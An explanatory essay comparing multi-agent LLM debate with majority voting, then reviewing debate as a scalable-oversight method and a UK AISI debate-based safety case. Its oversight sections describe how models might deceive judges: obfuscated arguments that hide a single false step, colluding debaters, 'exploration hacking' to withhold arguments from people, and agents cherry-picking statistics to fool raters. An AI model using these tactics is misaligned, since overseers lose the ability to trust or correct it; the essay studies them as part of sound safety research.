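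Voting's lead with Qwen, however, comes entirely from mathematics. Voting scored 99.0% on arithmetic and 94.0% on grade-school maths, against 76.0% and 88.7% for two rounds of debate. On the other five tests, debate tied once and was slightly ahead four times, averaging 70.3% against voting's 69.1%. With Llama, voting led outside mathematics as well, averaging 66.1% against 64.7% on the same five tests. These results suggest that, outside mathematics, debate's extra answers improve accuracy very little rather than doing harm.

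Stronger models also did about as well with voting as with debate. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on grade-school maths and two-round debate scored 94.0%. With three copies of GPT-4, debate was less than a point ahead of voting on common sense and less than a point behind on sentence completion.

The way answers are extracted can change whether debate or voting scores higher. Earlier experiments used a program to find the final answer in free text, and it sometimes missed correct ones. With the method of Du and colleagues, Qwen scored 75.3% on grade-school maths after debate and 67.0% with a vote. When the researchers told every agent to put its answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Agents that read one another's answers may also copy a layout the program can parse, so some of debate's early lead over voting may have come from better formatting.

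### Why counting answers doesn't help

*Debate or Vote* also offers a proof that debate doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the correct answer. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

In the model, an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and then uses them to draw an answer, so its chance of giving any answer is that answer's number divided by the sum of all the numbers. The agent updates its belief by adding one to an answer's number each time it sees an agent give that answer.

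Let *S* be the total of an agent's numbers and *p* its belief in the correct answer, so that the number for the correct answer is *pS*. The agent now sees *n* answers, of which *C* are correct. Its new belief is

(*pS* + *C*) / (*S* + *n*).

If the agents it sees are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of *C* is *np*. The expected new belief is then (*pS* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*), which is *p* again.

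An agent with numbers (3, 2), the first for the correct answer, starts at 60%. It sees five answers, including its own, from agents with the same belief. If three are correct, its numbers become (6, 4) and it stays at 60%. Four correct answers raise it to 70% and two lower it to 50%. Weighted by their probabilities, the rises and falls cancel out.

If five independent answers are each right 60% of the time, the majority answer is right 68.3% of the time. Voting therefore turns a small individual advantage into a larger collective one without any discussion.

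The theorem covers what each agent believes on average, but not the vote that follows a debate. We can work out that vote for the example. All five agents have seen the same five answers, so they share the same new belief when each answers again.

| Correct answers seen | Probability (%) | New belief (%) | New vote is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8 | 80 | 94.2 |
| 4 | 25.9 | 70 | 83.7 |
| 3 | 34.6 | 60 | 68.3 |
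| 2 | 23.0 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 40 | 31.7 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 30 | 16.3 |
| Average | | 60 | 66.7 |

After one exchange, the vote is right 66.7% of the time, slightly less often than before. The agents now tend to be right or wrong together, so voting improves accuracy less. The debate has also used ten answers, and a vote over ten independent answers, with ties broken by a coin flip, would be right 73.3% of the time. In this model, debate is therefore worse than voting with the same number of answers, although the theorem alone doesn't establish that.

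It is less certain how well the model fits real agents. The researchers tracked the average accuracy of the five individual agents by round and describe the lines as essentially flat. Most are, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% in round one to 40.5% in round five. With only 126 questions, that drop could be partly chance, but the line isn't flat. On arithmetic, Qwen's agents averaged 54.0% in round one, while a single agent working alone scored 81.4%. The paper numbers the unaided answers as round zero. If the table follows the same numbering, most of the drop happened in the first exchange, and the line is flat only because it starts afterwards.

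The more serious limitation is that the model's agents count answers and ignore arguments. Supporters of discussion claim that agents can tell a sound derivation from a guess. The theorem assumes that they don't try, so it can't refute this claim. It shows only that debate doesn't help if agents just count answers.

A rival theorem starts from the opposite assumption. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 proof in which agents treat one another's answers as evidence about a hidden concept behind the question. If at least one first answer fits the true concept better than any false one, the next round is more likely to be correct than it would have been without that answer. Under some further conditions, debate beats a vote over the first answers. But this requires a correct answer to look more convincing than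 a persuasive mistake, which is the point in dispute. Yoa and colleagues regard the two theorems as compatible because they describe different situations. Experiments are needed to show which situation real debates are in.

### The tests of 2026

The broadest equal-budget comparison is the one by Ferreira and colleagues between nine answers written in debate and nine independent ones. These are the averages over their 23 models:

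| Test | One agent (%) | Debate (%) | Vote over nine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school maths | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate and voting both beat a single agent wherever there was room to improve. Voting led debate by 2.3 points on common sense, the only difference between the two that is hard to attribute to chance. Debate also used more tokens and took 1.6 times as long.

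For biographies, Ferreira and colleagues pooled nine independent drafts instead of voting. Of the claims that judges could check, 64.6% were correct in the pooled drafts, compared with 55.6% after debate. This result matters because the case for debate looked strong on this task in 2023, although a reader would want a single finished biography rather than a pool of nine drafts.

Their debates first scored too low because some transcripts ran out of space. A transcript grows with every round, and some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. Once the transcript filled the space available to the model, agents returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked wrong. Debate trailed voting by 1.84 points in the original runs and by 0.06 after the researchers repeated the affected runs with more space. The parsing problem in the earlier experiment, by contrast, had favoured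 debate. Small differences between the two methods are hard to trust unless researchers have checked for both problems.

Besides a vote over fresh answers, another alternative to discussion is for agents to revise their own work without seeing anyone else's. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared this with debate in teams of ten identical agents that answered once and revised twice. In a third condition, each agent read solutions to unrelated problems instead of its peers' solutions. All conditions ended in a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts large numbers into grade-school math problems, and from five difficult MMLU subjects.

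| Test | Model | One answer (%) | Debate (%) | Revising alone (%) | Unrelated solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Hard MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

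Revising alone beat debate in all six rows, though the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The first row is the most informative because it covers 1,017 problems, compared with 100 for each of the others. In that row, Qwen did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading solutions to the problem it was solving. Qwen may still have picked up some useful arithmetic from the unrelated solutions, as the researchers note, but the result makes it hard to attribute debate's gain over a single answer to what the peers had written.

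Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard deserves less weight because the researchers limited answers on that test to 350 tokens. In a pilot, the same limit often kept Ministral from giving a readable answer to MMLU questions, so they raised it to 1,024 for MMLU. Ministral's maths score in debate may therefore reflect cut-off answers as much as harm from the debate itself.

Two rates from these experiments help explain when discussion raises accuracy at all. Let *a* be the probability that a wrong agent becomes right in a round, and *b* the probability that a right agent becomes wrong. If a share *p* of the agents is right, the expected change in that share is (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses this to derive a break-even point:

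*p*\* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A round of debate helps the average agent if accuracy starts below the break-even point and does harm if it starts above. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, *a* was 18.8% and *b* was 6.9%, so the break-even point is 73%. Qwen started far below that and improved. For Llama on the MMLU questions, the rates were 15.8% and 21.4%, which puts the break-even point at 42%. Llama started at 46% and got slightly worse. The same calculation gives the right direction of change in all six rows of the table. The check is rough because the final scores are votes and the starting scores are not, and because the formula assumes that an agent is equally easy to sway however many of its peers are right. It does show how debate can fix more errors than it causes and still lose to a vote, which also starts from many wrong answers but doesn't require any agent to change its answer.

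In a further test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted every token. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for three rounds. They scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over sixteen independent answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. Given the uncertainty, debate could be anywhere from 6.5 points worse than voting to 3.5 points better, so the test rules out a large benefit from debate but not a small one. When the copies received messages about other questions, they scored 55.0%, which suggests that the content of the messages played at most a modest role.

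The same paper collects results from nine studies, including several already described here. In 123 cases, a multi-agent system beat a single answer and a vote result was also available. In 53 of those cases, the system did not beat the vote. Across 474 comparisons that used a vote or a shared budget limit, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. The average deficit was only 1.2 points where a study had enforced a shared limit. The nine studies aren't a fair sample of the field, because six set out as sceptical audits, one supplies a third of the data, and some of the systems divide up work rather than debate.

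The exception among the nine is a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues, in which the multi-agent systems came out two points ahead. It plots accuracy against computation over a range of budgets, which is a better design than a test at one arbitrary budget. But the two-point lead comes from only two configurations, read off published curves at roughly comparable computation. Other results in the collection also suggest that the winner can depend on the budget. Multi-agent systems were 7.7 points ahead when models could reason for only 100 tokens, and 1.2 to 3.5 points behind at 500 or more. An agent may benefit more from another agent's work when its own reasoning is cut short.

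### Attempts to make debate beat a vote

If identical agents that only count votes gain nothing from debate, the obvious fix is to make the agents differ from each other or have them do more than count. Most such proposals improve on ordinary debate. But to show that discussion helps, they also need to beat a vote that uses the same models, information and budget.

Agents can give more weight to answers that sound more confident. Suppose the agent with numbers (3, 2) gives each correct answer a weight of 1.2 and each wrong one a weight of 0.8, because the correct ones sound surer. After three correct answers and two wrong ones, its belief rises to 6.6/10.2, or 64.7%, instead of staying at 60%. Its belief is then no longer a martingale and tends to move toward the correct answer, provided that confidence goes with being right. Bertalanič and Fortuna found extreme overconfidence in every configuration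 they tested, and debate made stated confidence a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Votes can also be weighted, and when Ferreira and colleagues weighted them by how accurate each model was on its own, the vote's lead over debate grew.

Another repair protects answers that are probably correct. *Debate or Vote* tests one rule that lets agents keep an answer if it matches the majority, and another that makes them adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. With Qwen and two rounds of debate, using the majority's answer in either way raised the average score from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still below the plain vote's 76.9%. A version that locked in every correct answer scored well above 80%, but that requires knowing which answers are correct.

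Giving copies of one model different characters has had mixed results. With roles such as doctor and psychologist, Qwen scored 84.2% on medical questions after two rounds of debate and 82.4% with a vote, a difference of five questions. Ferreira and colleagues tested such characters more thoroughly, choosing for each model the three that it represented as most different from one another. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 73.9% on common sense and from 91.2% to 88.5% on grade-school maths. Three nearly identical characters lowered accuracy even more, so variety wasn't the cause. Playing any character seems to make small models less accurate. Varying the randomness with which the copies chose their words made no measurable difference.

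Mixing different models is the most promising form of variety, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it in the full title of their otherwise critical paper. ReConcile was never compared with an equally large vote spread across its three models. Ferreira and colleagues made that comparison with smaller models. For each of 80 teams of three different models, they compared debate with a vote over nine answers from the same models. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a gap of one point, give or take about half a point. The gap was nearly the same on a second set of questions. Teams of five agents drawn from four models did as well in debate as in a vote, and in one arrangement, where two agents used the weakest model, debate beat the vote on MMLU by 2.8 points.

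In 19 cases, a mixed team of weak and middling models beat its own best member by at least ten points after debate. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points from debate and 16.4 from voting. It therefore makes sense for someone with several small models to ask all of them and take the most common answer. These experiments used open models, most of them small, so they don't show how well debate works among the strongest models of late 2026.

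Developers can also train models to debate. *ACC-Debate* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2024), for instance, trains one model to answer and another to criticise. In the break-even formula, training could raise the rate at which agents correct errors and lower the rate at which they abandon correct answers. Neither theorem rules this out. But training on a task may also improve the answers a model gives alone, so trained debaters should be compared with a vote among models with the same training. Yoa and colleagues add that the training is expensive, which a count of tokens per question doesn't reflect.

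Debate can use fewer tokens if it happens only when the first answer looks doubtful. In Yoa and colleagues' system, a leading agent answers alone, and the system checks how much probability the model gave to the words of its final answer. If that probability is low, a second agent criticises the answer and the leader revises it. If doubts remain, another agent offers support, and an expert agent may follow. On 500 competition maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% with this method, using about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote over seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and ordinary debate scored 74.8% with 11,800.

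A vote over five runs of the system used about as many tokens as the seven-answer vote and scored 88.0%. Of the results here, this comes closest to showing that discussion beats voting for the same number of tokens, but the lead is eight problems out of 500, with one model on one test. The result also doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of choosing when to discuss. A vote that used the same warning signs to draw extra answers only for doubtful questions would be a stronger baseline. The paper also reports a rare case in which ordinary debate beat voting. On the hardest maths problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 86.4% after debate and 84.7% with a vote, though the debate used two and a half times as many tokens.

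Disagreement among independent answers is another possible warning sign. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) allowed two small models up to 960 generated tokens for a single answer, a three-answer vote or a two-agent debate. On 300 questions that required combining several facts, debate was the best single method for Llama, at 43.7%. Choosing a successful method whenever there was one would have raised accuracy to 57.7%. Debate and voting therefore solve different questions, and predicting which method suits each question could improve accuracy considerably.

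Choosing which questions to debate is hard. The best simple rule was to debate only when all three votes differed. It gained 1.3 points over the best fixed method with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but both gains could be due to chance. When Llama's three answers all differed, debate fixed 16 of the vote's errors and spoiled only 2 correct answers. But debate fixed 47 errors in all, and in the other 31 cases at least two answers had agreed, so the rule never called for a debate. Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe but doesn't show where it is needed. Even in the safe cases, debate still needs to be compared with taking a few more samples, which might do just as well because a three-way vote is weakest when all three answers differ.

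Discussion has its clearest theoretical advantage over voting when each agent holds different evidence, because agents might combine that evidence through conversation, which a vote doesn't let them do. If every agent reads the same question, the transcript can't contain information about the answer that the question lacked. Discussion can then only help agents make better use of what they already have, and more samples or longer reasoning might do that too.

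Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a test of this kind, in which the evidence all five agents shared pointed to a wrong candidate and the evidence scattered among them pointed to the right one. Debate chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote over thirty answers from agents with the same partial views, which used almost the same number of tokens. But both did worse than guessing among the four candidates, which would have scored 25%, and agents given messages about other cases scored 24.8%. All five agents mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of debates. For this small model, giving one copy all the evidence in a single prompt worked far better than debate, scoring 92.5%.

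## The case for opposed debaters as a means of oversight

A vote among copies of a model helps when the copies make different mistakes, but it doesn't protect against a fault they all share, such as a habit of writing whatever human raters will approve. Debate for oversight is meant to prevent such habits by changing what training rewards.

### Work that raters cannot judge

A model can learn some tasks, such as picking up a block, by imitating people. Other tasks, such as controlling a robot's joints to make it do a backflip, are too hard for people to demonstrate but easy for them to rate. Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder tasks, where the work may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. Ratings then reward work that looks good, even if it is flawed.

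*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science project. The agent could calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups of people and then build its paper around the most surprising one. A rater who reads only the finished paper might approve it, and the agent would learn that the trick works.

A second model could look for such flaws, but the rater may not be able to tell whether its criticism is sound. The criticism may also have a flaw, which someone would have to point out, and so on. Irving and colleagues let this exchange continue until it reaches a point that a person can judge.

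### Why lying might be the harder job

The two debaters need to be about equally able, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues therefore propose using the same model for both and having it practise against itself, as the best Go programs do. Each debater's only reward is the judge's verdict. Since people don't have time to judge millions of debates, another model learns to predict their verdicts and judges most of the debates. This model can be weaker than the debaters if judging is easier than debating.

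Irving and colleagues claim, without proof, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that this has to be tested in each setting. They believe it because a lie must fit everything else the judge can check. They illustrate this with a game in which two people argue about whether a photo shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photo, and each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to invent another explanation, and eventually he makes a claim that Alice can disprove with her pixel. When people at OpenAI played the game informally, the honest player usually won.

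If lies tend to lose debates in training, the model should learn that honesty earns more reward. Irving and colleagues hope that training will approach an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing its strategy, and that both will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Debaters are not allowed to change their answers during the debate. In another of the paper's examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bob had a good enough reply to her original answer. In debate for accuracy, by contrast, agents are supposed to switch when they see a better answer.

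### Following one line of argument

The full case for an answer includes every argument, every reply and every reply to a reply, which is far too much to read. A debate follows only one path through these arguments, and the debaters choose it. An opponent who wants to win should attack the weakest part of the case, so a case that survives is probably sound throughout.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate might work for a large change to a computer program. One model writes the code and a second reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the calculation to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes a step that relies on a software library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the company runs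 a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version and decide the debate without understanding the rest of the code.

Counting prime numbers shows how quickly debate can narrow a dispute. There are 172 primes below 1,024, of which 97 are below 512 and 75 above. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and if the two counts add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after ten splits only one number remains. The judge checks whether it is prime. A debate about the primes below a billion would need only thirty splits. But Bob has to know at each step which half contains the error, and this requirement later proved to be a serious weakness.

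### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used images instead. The debaters saw a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST dataset and took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each debater's pixels by trying thousands of possible continuations on the judge.

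| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels (%) | Debate, liar can change its claim (%) | Debate, both must state a digit first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |

The judge was much more accurate after a debate than when it saw random pixels, even though a liar had chosen half of the pixels it saw in the debate. The results in the last column are stronger than they may look, because the honest debater got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies. An honest helper with no opponent might have improved the judge's accuracy even more, but a supervisor can't know in advance which helper is honest.

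Making the liar commit to one digit helped the honest debater a great deal, especially with four pixels. Without that rule, the liar could wait and pick whichever wrong digit fit the pixels already revealed. When the liar won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this is because debaters could not reveal black pixels. An honest debater could not show a gap where an 8 would have a line.

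The experiment supports the idea that opposition makes evidence more informative, but its conditions were very favourable. The evidence consisted of pixels, which can mislead but can't be false as sentences can. The judge was a fixed program with no prior bias toward any answer, and the debaters' advantage over it was more information rather than better reasoning.

### An analogy from complexity theory

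Irving and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think a weak judge could supervise much stronger debaters. They treat the judge as a computer program whose running time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the question. Alone, it can solve problems in the class P. If one model gives it a solution to check, it can also settle problems in NP, which may be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. If two opposed models debate for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a much larger class containing all problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. The judge doesn't need to understand the moves, because it can count the score after two perfect players finish the game.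 The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should instead centre on learning.

### What the proposal does not claim

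Debate for oversight aims to get a model to report honestly what it already knows, so it can succeed without making the debaters more accurate. Irving and colleagues worry that debate could make models weaker, because some of their capacity would go into arguing. They hope that looking for counterarguments will also improve a model's thinking, but the proposal doesn't depend on that improvement.

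Debate doesn't require the debaters to agree or every question to have an answer. A debater may argue that a question can't be settled, and the judge should reward this if the other debater can't show otherwise.

A single debate between existing models is only a proxy for the training scheme. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes training that makes honesty a model's best policy from checks that catch a model's falsehoods while it is in use. The 2018 proposal aims for the first. Debaters that were never rewarded for winning may not have learned how to exploit the judge's weaknesses, or how to expose an opponent who does. Their debates could make the method look better or worse than it would be after training.

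### Arguments too tangled to refute

The most serious theoretical objection came from tests with human debaters. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe debates about physics problems, judged by people who knew little physics. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. The researchers called these obfuscated arguments.

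In a simple case, Alice falsely claims that a large number, the product of two primes, has no factors. A quick test can show that it has factors, but ordinary computers have no known fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about some range, but he would have to find a factor to say which one.

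Barnes and Christiano also describe a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If Bob doesn't know whether A is true, he can't tell which. Alice then defends each of her two assertions in the same way. After ten levels she has made 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random will almost always find it correct.

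A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest experts may need them too. When an honest expert presents a thousand steps, a dishonest opponent can reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees steps that hold up when checked and a critic who can't point to the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is reliable only for arguments short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors wouldn't change the conclusion. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

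One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) shows that an honest debater can then win with a moderate amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses far more. But whoever wrote a large program would have to explain in advance why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that people can check may be too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

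### Estimating instead of refuting

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Bob estimate probabilities instead of finding the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If she is right about the direction, her reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate was. A human judges the last claim.

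Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points and her reward is small. If she hides an error the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, without using vastly more computation than Alice, can always find estimates that she can't, on average, tell from the truth. Hiding an error therefore gains her almost nothing, and her reward depends mainly on whether her original answer was right.

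This guarantee assumes that an honest Alice can answer all of her own smaller claims, and that there are only a few of them at each step, because Bob's work grows exponentially with their number. It also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob has found the best response to Alice's strategy. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Three of the researchers later found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

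Stability, the most restrictive assumption, means that a small chance of error in each smaller claim can't easily overturn the conclusion. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing, so a lower *ρ* is better. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 100, because a 1% risk at each step could add up to certain failure.

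Li and colleagues base a simpler protocol on the same idea. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are false examples. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of exposing her, even if he doesn't know which are false. If she lists only 50 papers, a single false example could reverse the majority, and his chance could be as low as one in fifty. In that case, Bob may object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

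When an argument has several levels, Bob must pick a false claim at every level. With *d* levels, his chance of catching a lie is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. For *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so the debate has to be repeated thousands of times to be reliable. Checking every claim would take far more work, since five levels of 99 claims each lead to about 9.5 billion final claims. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol's guarantee applies to each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only for verdicts can do substantially better.

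Whether these protocols are useful therefore depends on how many important arguments are stable. Both groups of researchers argue that people should distrust a conclusion that requires many uncertain judgments to all be right. This is reasonable for a review of medical studies, but a mathematical proof fails if one step does, and one bug can make a program unsafe. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the author supply many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single test. Where no stable argument is available, their protocol is safe but unhelpful, because it rejects the claim even if it is true.

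### Persuasive falsehoods and biased judges

Irving and colleagues admit that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. They reply that the other debater earns its reward by exposing deception, while a model trained in the ordinary way can also learn to fool its raters and has no opponent to stop it.

An opponent helps less if the rules leave room for evasion. Barnes and Christiano's dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, used ambiguous words, and made true statements that were misleading when taken together. The researchers responded with a stricter format and let debaters argue about which answer the statements supported. They also introduced cross-examination for debates between models. The system saves a copy of the debater at each statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the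 later debate, so it can't adjust its definition to fit.

Rewarding debaters only for winning would teach them to exaggerate their confidence. If the true chance of something is 98%, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore changed the reward to score the stated probabilities, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes.

None of these rules helps if the judge is biased. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and may reject a true premise that both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, selecting good ones and training them. Barnes and Christiano found many of their online judges careless, and kept only those who correctly answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test.

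Careful selection of judges can reduce mistakes but may not remove a bias they all share. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects random errors to cancel out over many debates but considers systematic errors one of the hardest problems for debate. Even if people could hear every possible argument, shared biases might lead them to the wrong answer, and perfect training would then reproduce that answer. Irving gives the example of automated safety research, where many organisations plan to use scalable oversight and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. One proposal is to let debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased.

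### Debaters who work together

Two copies of one model might cooperate against the judge. The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent this, since the debaters can't both gain from a deal. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected this because they could then agree on the same lie. They also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal calculations, which would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not always easy to refute.

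The zero-sum rule works only if the debaters try to maximize their reward. If both copies had a hidden goal, one might accept a loss rather than reveal an argument they wanted to hide from people. Training can correct this only if a debater at some point makes the argument and is rewarded for it. UK AISI uses the term "exploration hacking" for deliberately avoiding strategies that would be rewarded. It proposes several ways to detect this, such as training one debater further while holding the other fixed, to see whether the first starts making winning arguments it had withheld, but says it doesn't yet know how to rule it out reliably. A similar problem arises if the model that stands in for human judges colludes with the debaters.

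### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (UK AISI, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to make a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here, the system does AI research for its developer in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for about twelve hours at a time and sends back a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. The developer uses the research paper only if it passes several debates about whether its claims are true.

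The safety argument has four parts. Training must bring the debaters close to an equilibrium, and the system must rarely give wrong answers at that equilibrium. Continued training during use must keep the error rate low. Finally, the few remaining errors must not cause unacceptable harm, even if the system chooses them as cleverly as possible.

The first part needs evidence that exploration hacking isn't happening. The second part relies on prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments, so it also requires stable arguments, as well as human judgments without large systematic errors. The last two work only where many bad actions would be needed to cause a disaster, because further training can't undo a disaster that has already happened. UK AISI expects that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet this condition. It says that even for the limited use it describes,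 the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques".

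## Whether debate makes a weaker judge more accurate

A safety case built on debate works only if judges decide better after hearing the debaters than they would alone. Kenton and colleagues recount that in the first experiments, one or two rounds of argument between people did not significantly improve judges' answers to questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues later found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4.

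### Stories the judge has not read

Model debaters did much better in 2024, when Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could see.

| Judge | Unaided (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

GPT-4-Turbo argued in both formats. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model imitating the judge's preferences picked the most persuasive one. Every transcript had the same 900-word limit, so debate's advantage did not come from giving the judge more to read. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between judging without the story and judging with full access to it.

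Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters. Their confidence helped predict whether they were right. They were at least 75% sure in 65% of their judgments, and 94% of those judgments were correct. When judges chose the wrong answer, it was usually because the honest debater had picked poor quotations.

The tool that verifies quotations gives debate an important advantage in this setting. Khan and colleagues expect that without it, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. The judge also lacked facts rather than ability, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate helps when the judge is less capable than the debaters.

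### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Consultants in these experiments defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always agreed with them would score exactly 50%, however accurate it was alone. Khan and colleagues' model judge came close to always agreeing, siding with the consultant about 90% of the time, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If it agreed with, say, 94% of the consultants defending the right answer and 86% of those defending the wrong one, it would be right in (94 + 14)/2 = 54% of cases, the score in the table.

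*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* treats debate's lead over consultancy as a modest finding, because it shows only that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear a single side that is wrong half the time.

Letting the consultant choose its answer creates the opposite problem. Current models usually choose correctly on easy questions, so a judge that believed everything would look accurate while supervising nothing. The benchmark avoids both problems by measuring how much a model gains from honesty. Let *p*₁ be the probability the judge puts on the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*₂ the probability it puts on the false answer after a model has argued for that. The gain from honesty is

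log *p*₁ − log *p*₂.

Suppose a consultant who defends 595 gems in the treasure-chest problem leaves the judge 80% confident in that answer, while one who defends 560 leaves the judge 60% confident in that one. The consultant gains log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 in natural logarithms, by being honest. In a debate between identical models that speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is honest, so the judge's probabilities for the two answers must add up to one. If the judge ends at 80% for 595, the gain from honesty is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39.

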